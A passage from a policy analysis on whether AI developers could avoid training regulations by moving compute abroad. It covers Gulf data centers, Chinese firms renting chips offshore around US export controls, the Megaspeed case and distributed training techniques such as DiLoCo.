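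Two of the people who spoke to Reuters expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with extra protection, and only the rest to move elsewhere. The completion of two buildings in December is consistent with this. Reuters uses "first phase" for the full 1 GW of Stargate UAE. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the two completed buildings are for 200 MW, and G42's caption there calls only these buildings the first phase of the campus. If the sources meant the full 1 GW, the UAE will still have one site with about 2 million H100e, and the other 4 GW will be spread out. If they meant only the two completed buildings, even Stargate UAE may end up in several places.

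On one site, a developer could train as American developers do now, whereas a campus split across several smaller sites would need long-distance links and training methods that work over them. Smaller sites are harder to knock out all at once, but they also make the Gulf less distinctive, since many other countries can offer a few hundred megawatts.

### The case for and against training there

Alexander had almost finished his paper when the war began. He added a section on its effects, but still expects the region to remain prominent in AI. Its sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, and its governments can approve land, power and construction quickly because a few leaders make the decisions. He sees no public opposition to data centers in the Gulf, where consumers' electricity is subsidized and political protest is rare. In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or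 delayed dozens of projects.

Cheap energy is part of his argument. Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project in October 2025 at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest price on record. The hot climate offsets some of the saving, because data centers in the region use about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with a world average of 1.54.

Cheap power alone would hardly persuade a developer to move. At that regional average, a cluster with 1,000 MW of IT power would use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour would save about $160 million a year. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, so even a five-cent advantage would save only about 2 percent of that sum each year. Getting a gigawatt connected a year earlier would be worth far more, so the speed of Gulf governments is a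 better reason to move than their electricity prices.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives four reasons for caution. Spies or insiders could steal model weights or sabotage a system. Local law could compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. A host government could use its control over the data centers as leverage in a dispute, because the companies using them would need years to rebuild elsewhere. And no agreement with the host can guarantee that a data center would survive a war. Brookings considers hardened construction and air defenses costly, and doubts they would reliably stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones.

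The paper is a first outline for a longer project, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of these events are. It argues that governments should decide which work can go to which country, and on what conditions, but it doesn't conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable.

Some of the dangers also apply to data centers that only serve a frontier model. They still need a complete copy of the weights, so moving the training back to Texas would not protect that model from theft in Abu Dhabi. Training there would also expose the developer's code, data and unreleased models to theft. A bigger difference is how much the developer depends on the site. When a site that serves customers fails, the company can usually redirect them to another one, though service will be slower. If it loses its main training cluster, it can resume from a saved copy of the weights, but only after finding a few hundred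 thousand available chips.

Together, the two papers suggest that the Gulf is a good place to add some computing capacity, but not to put all of it. A developer that wanted to avoid American rules for one training run could accept the risk of a few months in Abu Dhabi, but one that moved all its research there would be exposed to Iranian drone attacks and Emirati politics for as long as it stayed.

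### Local rules and borrowed law

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had a general AI law at the end of 2025. The UAE's 2024 AI charter and Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles are voluntary. Both countries have binding personal data laws, which can affect what goes into a training set, and strict online content laws, which can affect what a finished model may tell users. Neither had a publicly known rule requiring a license for training runs above a certain size.

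Having few written rules does not make a developer's freedom secure, though. Alexander admires the speed of the Gulf's centralized governments but warns that relying on a few officials and royals can lead to sudden policy reversals. A developer that left California over a statute it disliked, which it could have challenged in court, would then depend on the continued goodwill of a ruling family.

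Saudi Arabia has proposed a way to reassure foreigners who distrust its legal system. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow some data centers in the kingdom to operate under foreign law. People often call such a site a data embassy. The draft has three versions:

- **Private hub:** a foreign government has a data center for its own use, and its own law applies there.
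- **Extended hub:** a company runs the data center under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the law of a partner country applies to its services.
- **Virtual hub:** a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government has approved, and Saudi courts help to enforce orders from that country's courts.

The draft would leave less room for regulatory arbitrage than it first appears to, because it mainly concerns stored data and who may demand access to it. A developer might hope to pick the law of the most permissive country on offer, much as shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, but a training run in Riyadh would still legally take place there. The draft also could not cancel the conditions that the US government attaches to chips.

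A hub under US law would again subject an American developer to some of the law it had left behind. Larch's imagined license for runs on US soil still would not automatically apply, because the chips would be on Saudi soil. Congress would have to extend the license to such hubs, or the two governments would have to agree on it.

### American control without American AI law

Suppose Larch rents part of the Abu Dhabi campus from Oracle and trains a model there with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The imagined license would not apply. The two governments' May 2025 announcement covers who may use the compute and how to keep the technology from reaching others, but it does not extend American rules on AI development to the campus. In this narrow sense, the Gulf is a separate jurisdiction, and Larch avoids the license by training there.

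Washington could undo that success without a new treaty. It could give orders to Oracle, which is an American company. BIS could require anyone who wants chips in the UAE to follow American training rules there, withdraw the July 2026 exemptions, or let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027.

A cutoff would not stop a run already under way. With the first 200 MW fully equipped, Larch's run would take about 23 days, and the government might not learn of it in time unless Oracle had to report it. Officials could learn of the run through the customer checks in the agreement, but the stated purpose of those checks is to control access to the technology, and a Californian company would probably pass them.

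The UAE has some leverage of its own. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it co-founded Stargate. Alexander quotes a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that without Gulf capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The UAE also supported the United States in the war. An administration that cut off Abu Dhabi's chips would have to give up some of this money and goodwill, and American cloud companies with buildings there would also object.

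The deals therefore extend American control over chips into the Gulf and let American officials decide how to use it. They would probably use it against a developer that openly defied them, but might well not use it against one that moved to avoid a state law those officials disliked. The UAE exemptions already favor OpenAI and xAI over Anthropic, which has spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon.

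## What does the offshore training of Chinese companies show?

Since October 2022, US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese companies have responded by training on those chips in other countries. Most rented them from local operators, which US law generally seemed to allow until BIS changed the rules in November 2026. This is the clearest case so far of developers moving training abroad to get around a law. But the law was an export control, not an AI safety rule, and the government that made it had no authority over the developers.

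### Who trained where

Chinese companies began renting access to advanced chips soon after the first export controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, used third parties to rent access to Nvidia's A100, a leading chip at the time.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest Chinese developers, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Offshore training had grown since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek instead trained in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips.

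Press reports describe four arrangements in enough detail to estimate their size. *The Wall Street Journal* reported those in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the *Financial Times* reported the one in Japan. The estimates assume eight H100s per server, 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and 40 percent utilization.

| Chinese company | Host country | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
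|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 2,400 | 3.3 years |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | 1.4 years |
| Tencent | Japan | Up to 15,000 Blackwells | 38,000 | 11 weeks |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells (planned) | 90,000 | 32 days |

ByteDance's planned cluster, the largest of the four, would have about 6 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. It could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than ten months.

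A large company may have several such deals, and nobody outside the companies knows the total. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers had a fairly good idea of how many chips China made and bought, but not how many it rented. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

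The developers could train models abroad without relocating their staff. In the first Malaysian case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. Together the drives held about 4.8 million gigabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over a network. But the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese law required companies to keep personal data in China, so they did any training on that data at home.

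The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The remote use would not clearly have broken US law, and the accusation does not establish where Moonshot trained the model.

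### Why renting was thought to be lawful

US export law developed around the movement of goods. When a Malaysian company bought Nvidia chips for a data center in Johor, the chips were going to Malaysia, and the US government did not require a license for that at the time. A Chinese customer who then sent data to the center and received model weights back had not imported any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long accepted that renting out computing power was not an export, and Stanciuc still described such rentals as legal in August 2026.

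Buying chips, by contrast, had required a license since 2023 for companies based in China, wherever they operated. Some may still have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries between May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and BIS's guidance a year later. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who put the number of chips bought this way in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter.

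ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy chips, but an independent Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one and rent them to ByteDance. In either case, the chips could sit in the same building and run the same training job. This closely fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage, since only the buyer changed.

BIS now questions whether all of these arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS could point to two older rules. If a local operator bought chips solely for one Chinese customer, BIS might treat the customer as the real recipient, who needed a license under the 2023 requirement. BIS also warned in May 2025 that exporters might need a license if they knew a Chinese company would use the chips to train models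 for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The companies can reply, with good reason, that the license requirement for companies based in China did not previously cover renting. According to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), BIS itself called the new rule a "logical extension" of that requirement, which presumably would not have needed extending if it already covered renting. The sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act made the same argument about the existing controls.

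The November rule mainly affects the future business of data centers that already serve Chinese companies. Operators that do not get a license within 90 days will "face future export restrictions", which would make it hard for them to get new chips. That may worry them more than a fine for past conduct.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. That business was legal on the usual reading of the law, but US investigators suspect the company of also sending Nvidia chips into China.

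The suspicion rests partly on Bloomberg's report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These figures do not show where the other 50,000 were, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, allows that none of them may have reached China.

The investigations have been slow. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected its sites with the Singapore police. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country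 to Malaysia.

On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List. They now need a license for anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not state in the rule that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the American and Singaporean investigations were still open the day after the listing (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

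The case became a scandal because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China calls the spying claims "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Megaspeed executive, also surnamed Huang, resigned in November and returned as chief executive less than two weeks later.

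The delay matters more than the scandal for the question of where companies can train. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department held up the listing for months. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government could legally have acted against an offshore provider but held back for diplomatic reasons.

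### Chips smuggled into China

Developers who train offshore rent chips where they are instead of having them smuggled into China. Estimates of smuggling are therefore weak evidence about offshore training, but they give a sense of how much compute can escape the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, a little under half the current capacity of Colossus 2.

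Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways:

- **Missing chips.** Epoch AI added up public allegations about chips that had been diverted or had gone missing, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced the total for claims that might be false or overstated, then raised it because investigators and journalists had probably found only about a quarter of the smuggling. The result was a median of about 530,000 H100e.
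- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the amount each one probably sold, then added an allowance for sales outside this market. The median was about 700,000 H100e.

It then combined the two, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The two methods give fairly similar results, but both rely on thin evidence. The Megaspeed allegation and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and as of April 2026 courts had not yet tested most of the allegations.

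China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The trade records do not prove that smugglers moved that many chips, because two countries often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

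### Four years before Washington acted

The remote-access loophole was open from October 2022 to November 2026, long enough for about 15 consecutive 100-day training runs. The government knew about it for most of that time. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the supply of chips to countries such as Malaysia, but the Trump administration dropped it. The Commerce Department later shelved a draft rule on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc reports that BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing Chinese companies' access abroad a few days after the White House accused Moonshot. The remote-access rule came three months later, during the Megaspeed scandal.

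The gap for foreign subsidiaries lasted about a year, and BIS could close it more easily because it only had to confirm an existing requirement.

These events follow the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, in which a government regulates, companies evade the law and the government extends it. The old controls depended on where a chip went and who received it. The new control also depends on where the customer is headquartered, which a company cannot change by renting chips abroad.

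A company might still move its headquarters. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. But Manus built its product on other companies' models and didn't need a large training cluster. Alibaba or ByteDance would have far more to move, and the Chinese government would probably object.

### What the new rule is likely to change

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would leave everyone in China with less advanced compute and probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule might affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. Two weeks after the rule was announced, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives.

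Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies can therefore shift their spending to domestic chips much faster than Chinese factories can replace the lost computing power.

Lenders reacted before BIS had punished anyone under the rule. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November, four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent had faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. Banks also began to demand export-control clauses in their contracts. The Malaysian government told data centers to comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), although the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment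 there since 2021.

Rhodium Group compares two paths for US policy. If the US government strictly enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the licenses for H200 sales to China, then in 2027 the compute installed in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. If it made a deal that let Chinese companies rent compute from US hyperscalers, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Rhodium considers a policy between the two most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

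Because the rule is based on what suppliers know, enforcement will depend heavily on how carefully operators check who their customers are and who owns them. Stanciuc expects Nvidia and other chipmakers to fight any limit on access to overseas data centers. If a court interpreted BIS's powers narrowly, the gap could reopen until Congress passed the remote-access bill.

### Would it work for an American or European developer?

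An American or European developer could copy the method but would be in a different legal position. The Chinese companies were avoiding a foreign government's controls on chips, and their own government had little reason to stop them. A developer trying to escape safety rules would usually be escaping rules set by its own government.

| | Chinese developer avoiding US export controls | American developer avoiding a federal safety rule | European developer avoiding an EU safety rule |
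|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rule-maker give the developer orders? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Can it cut off the supply of chips? | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, through chipmaking equipment |
| Does the developer need its market? | Usually not | Yes | Usually |
| Can the developer get enough chips at home? | No | Yes | Not for the largest runs |

Larch would find renting easier than ByteDance did, because the November control does not apply to American customers and Larch would not have to hide its identity. The rule may also make some capacity available. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that it has put Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand at risk, and their owners may soon be looking for other tenants.

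A cluster the size of the one ByteDance planned would be enough to avoid Larch's imagined license, but too small to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. Still, Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. A government therefore cannot assume that a model is harmless because it was trained at a smaller site.

Larch would have less reason to train abroad than the Chinese companies, which accepted the trouble because they could not get enough of the best chips at home. Larch already rents such chips in Texas, so a safety rule would have to be very burdensome before a smaller cluster in Malaysia looked better.

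The US government could also respond to Larch more directly, by extending the license requirement to every run by an American company. Larch would then have to obey even if no chip supplier or foreign operator cooperated. But the government might not act quickly. It waited four years in a case it considered a matter of national security, partly to protect trade and relations with China. If Larch left to avoid a safety rule, developers would lobby against extending the rule, and some officials might prefer to weaken it at home.

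The comparison with China is closer for a European developer in one respect, because its government cannot simply cut off the chips the developer rents abroad. The EU would have to rely on its power over the company and the European market, as the AI Act already does.

The November rule may be most useful to safety regulators as a model for enforcement. It gives data-center operators a reason to find out who is behind a large order for compute. A government could adapt these checks to verify that a customer has a license for its training run, much as Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies. This would work abroad only if operators there cooperated or depended on that government for new chips.

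## Does frontier training have to happen in one large data center?

A frontier training run does not have to happen in one data center. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and in 2026 it trained a smaller model across four regions of the United States. But the largest completed run over the public internet used about 1/2,000 of the compute of a frontier run, and no developer has publicly reported a frontier run spread over distant campuses. The argument against relocation assumes that a developer cannot replace one large site with many small ones. That assumption is right for thousands of tiny sites but doubtful for five or ten medium-sized ones.

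### Why chips in a run exchange results

Developers usually divide a training run by data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of examples. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list with one small correction for every weight in the model. Before the next step can begin, the groups must average their gradients and apply the result, so that all copies of the model stay identical.

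Distance slows this exchange in two ways. A signal in optical fiber needs about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, which is usually tolerable. Sending all the data takes much longer, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the time for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) that needed about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that chips in the company's Atlanta data center exchange data at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), about 13,000 times as fast.

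### How rare synchronization cuts the traffic

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It lets sites work alone for long periods:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference sums up what it learned.
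3. The sites average their differences.
4. They apply the average to the starting weights, along with part of the previous corrections to keep the direction steady, and begin again from the result.

Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, each step takes 10 seconds, and the sites exchange one 16-bit number per parameter. Each exchange then sends 200 gigabytes in each direction.

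| Schedule | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average speed needed | Data sent over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per number | 200 GB | 10 seconds | 160 Gbps | 20 million GB |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 200 GB | 83 minutes | 0.32 Gbps | 40,000 GB |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 50 GB | 83 minutes | 0.08 Gbps | 10,000 GB |

Exchanging corrections every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and using fewer bits for each number cuts it by another factor of four. Developers can reduce it further by sending only the largest corrections and saving the rest for a later exchange.

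Sites can also keep training while they exchange data. In Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, they send the model in fragments, one after another, instead of stopping to send it all at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's newest version, in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

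Google chose this design mainly to cope with hardware failure. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a run divided into eight independent groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could drop broken chips. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, which would help a developer who had to combine whatever hardware was available in several countries.

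*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same kind of network. Data centers can often get this much bandwidth from existing connections.

The links between sites might not need to be very reliable. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometers of fiber and found that about 5 bits per number were enough, and that sites could miss 2 percent of the exchanges with little effect on training. These figures come from a toy network with 22,000 parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. In a test with a small language model, even very rare errors in the few bits that set the scale of the other numbers ruined the run.

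### What rare synchronization costs

When sites train separately, their models diverge, and averaging several good models does not always produce a good one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares this to two hikers descending parallel valleys, where the point halfway between the hikers may be on the hill that separates the valleys. The problem grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get larger.

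Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that training across eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Extrapolating the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. The May 2026 paper gives similar figures for small numbers of sites, about 1.3 for two and 1.7 for seven. Both estimates rely heavily on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

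Google's newer results are better. Its models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained across eight groups of chips, did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. In one comparison, they averaged 64.1 percent, and the conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent. Google also found that the method compared better with conventional training as models grew. If that continues, the overhead of training a frontier model across eight sites would be much less than 50 percent, but such a model may have a hundred times as many parameters as the largest one in these comparisons.

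### The largest distributed runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run of the same name, the largest completed over the public internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system checked contributions and rewarded participants. Participants exchanged results every 30 steps, compressing them more than 146-fold. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants took part, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Together they had roughly 400 H100e, about as much as a single row of racks in a large data center.

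| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger is a run of 10^27 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2,100 |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | 3,500 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 17,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 32,000 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but one about three years behind.

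*Agora* (2026) reports that training Pluralis-8B took 40 days in May and June 2026, and that its developers opened the run to the public after the first 5,000 steps. Other projects have trained larger models, but only briefly. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, which demonstrated training with 107 billion parameters over links of only 1 Gbps. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run with 100 billion parameters on single chips around the world, at about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center. That project splits the model's layers between locations, so no participant has to hold the whole model.

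*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the frontier run in the table. Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will gather enough compute for a frontier run this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

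These projects started with little hardware, so their size is poor evidence of what a rich developer could do. Larch could rent tens of thousands of chips at each of several sites and connect them with much faster links.

### Training across a company's own campuses

The largest AI companies have reason to train across several sites because one place may not have enough power or land. Microsoft has used a private fiber network to connect its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* places about 700 miles apart. The company plans to add more sites and have them work on the same training job, according to its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses together now have about 1.2 million H100e. Microsoft's announcements in November 2025 described what the network was built to do but did not name a model trained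 across both campuses. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said at the time that nobody else had yet reached the scale that required training across regions.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that in May 2025 Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

The same article examines a much larger, hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, 10 gigawatts of power and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The sites would exchange results after every step, as they would in a single data center, so the model's quality would not suffer. Only speed and cost matter:

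- Finishing about 1.8 million steps in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
- The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, an exchange is about 1.15 million gigabits.
- At 6 million Gbps, the exchange takes 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel around the ring.

Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, training would take less than 5 percent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get enough power, because multiple sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more points of failure.

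A ring of that length could connect several European countries as easily as several American states. Connecting sites across an ocean is harder. The MAREA cable between Virginia and Spain can carry about 200,000 Gbps, so one exchange for the same model would take almost 6 seconds, longer than the training step. If the sites exchanged results only every 100 steps, the exchanges would take about 1 percent of the training time, though each one would still need the whole cable.

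Even the smallest of the 23 sites in this example would have about 275,000 H100e, more than three times as many as Huawei's Horinger campus. The analysis therefore shows that several large sites can replace one enormous site, but it provides much less evidence about whether a few hundred server rooms could.

### The estimates for very small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines training across very small sites. It considers a proposed international agreement that would require governments to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could train in up to two years using clusters below that limit, linked by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. The simulator multiplies the compute by efficiency factors for infrequent synchronization,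 compression and drift between copies of the model, with drift usually causing the largest loss.

| Target (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Compute needed for an equally good, well-proportioned model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

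The last column falls behind the target because small clusters have little memory. They can hold only fairly small models, and training a small model on ever more data brings diminishing returns. At 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model would be about as good as one that a normal data center could train with a fifth of the compute.

The penalty in time is even larger. The 4,706 clusters contain about 75,000 H100s. In one data center, at 40 percent utilization, those chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in 38 days instead of two years. A 10^27 FLOP run across distributed clusters would be far beyond what the simulation covers.

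Much of the penalty comes from the slow connections and the limit on cluster size. Hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs $31 million with 100 Mbps connections, about three times as much as in a single data center, but $13 million with 1 Gbps connections. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly if the clusters can be larger. A developer that moved abroad openly would have no reason to accept slow connections or small clusters.

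The estimates become less certain as the runs get larger. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which at 10^26 FLOP means tens of trillions of words or word fragments. Rahman considers it well established that distributed training can pass the existing legal thresholds, but sees substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

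Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder for a government to detect, but does not change the developer's legal duties under a law such as California's SB 53, which counts all the compute behind a model. To help governments detect such runs, the paper recommends registering clusters by memory as well as computing speed, tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. Chip tracking is especially useful because distributed training is less efficient and needs more chips. According to the paper, limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic would probably achieve little. US export rules already account for distributed hardware in one respect, by adding up the capacity of linked data centers.

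A training run spread across several countries would also be harder to stop. A system that can keep training when one site loses power can also keep training when a court closes that site, as long as the other sites have a recent copy of the weights.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Pre-training is the hardest part of training to spread across data centers, because the chips constantly have to combine their corrections to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, a program scores the attempts, and training chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work as answering customers, and chips in different places can do it without exchanging data.

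The traffic is light, and most of it is model weights going out to the distant sites. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is 1,000 gigabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10 Gbps link. A billion tokens (words or word fragments) of finished attempts are only about 4 gigabytes and take a few seconds to send back. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the distant sites do not have to wait for each new version of the weights, and they often work with one that is two to five updates old.

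The best public measurement of how the work divides comes from INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2025 with contributions from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, or about 80 percent of the total. The share was high partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, since the model could learn nothing from them. The share could be quite different in other projects.

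Frontier developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose it took half of a 10^27 FLOP run, and generation took 80 percent of that half, as in INTELLECT-2. Then 4 × 10^26 FLOP could move to distant sites with ordinary connections. Larch could do that part in Malaysia or Portugal, and even in the countries that Lehdonvirta and colleagues assign to the Compute South because their chips are better suited to running finished models than to training.

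That alone would not exempt Larch from its imagined license, because the other 6 × 10^26 FLOP would stay in Texas, well above the threshold of 10^26. The same move could bring a smaller model below the threshold, and the drafter of a territorial license would have to decide whether generating practice attempts counts as training. Larch would also have to put a copy of its unreleased model at every site, where someone might steal it.

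### What could a developer spread over several countries today?

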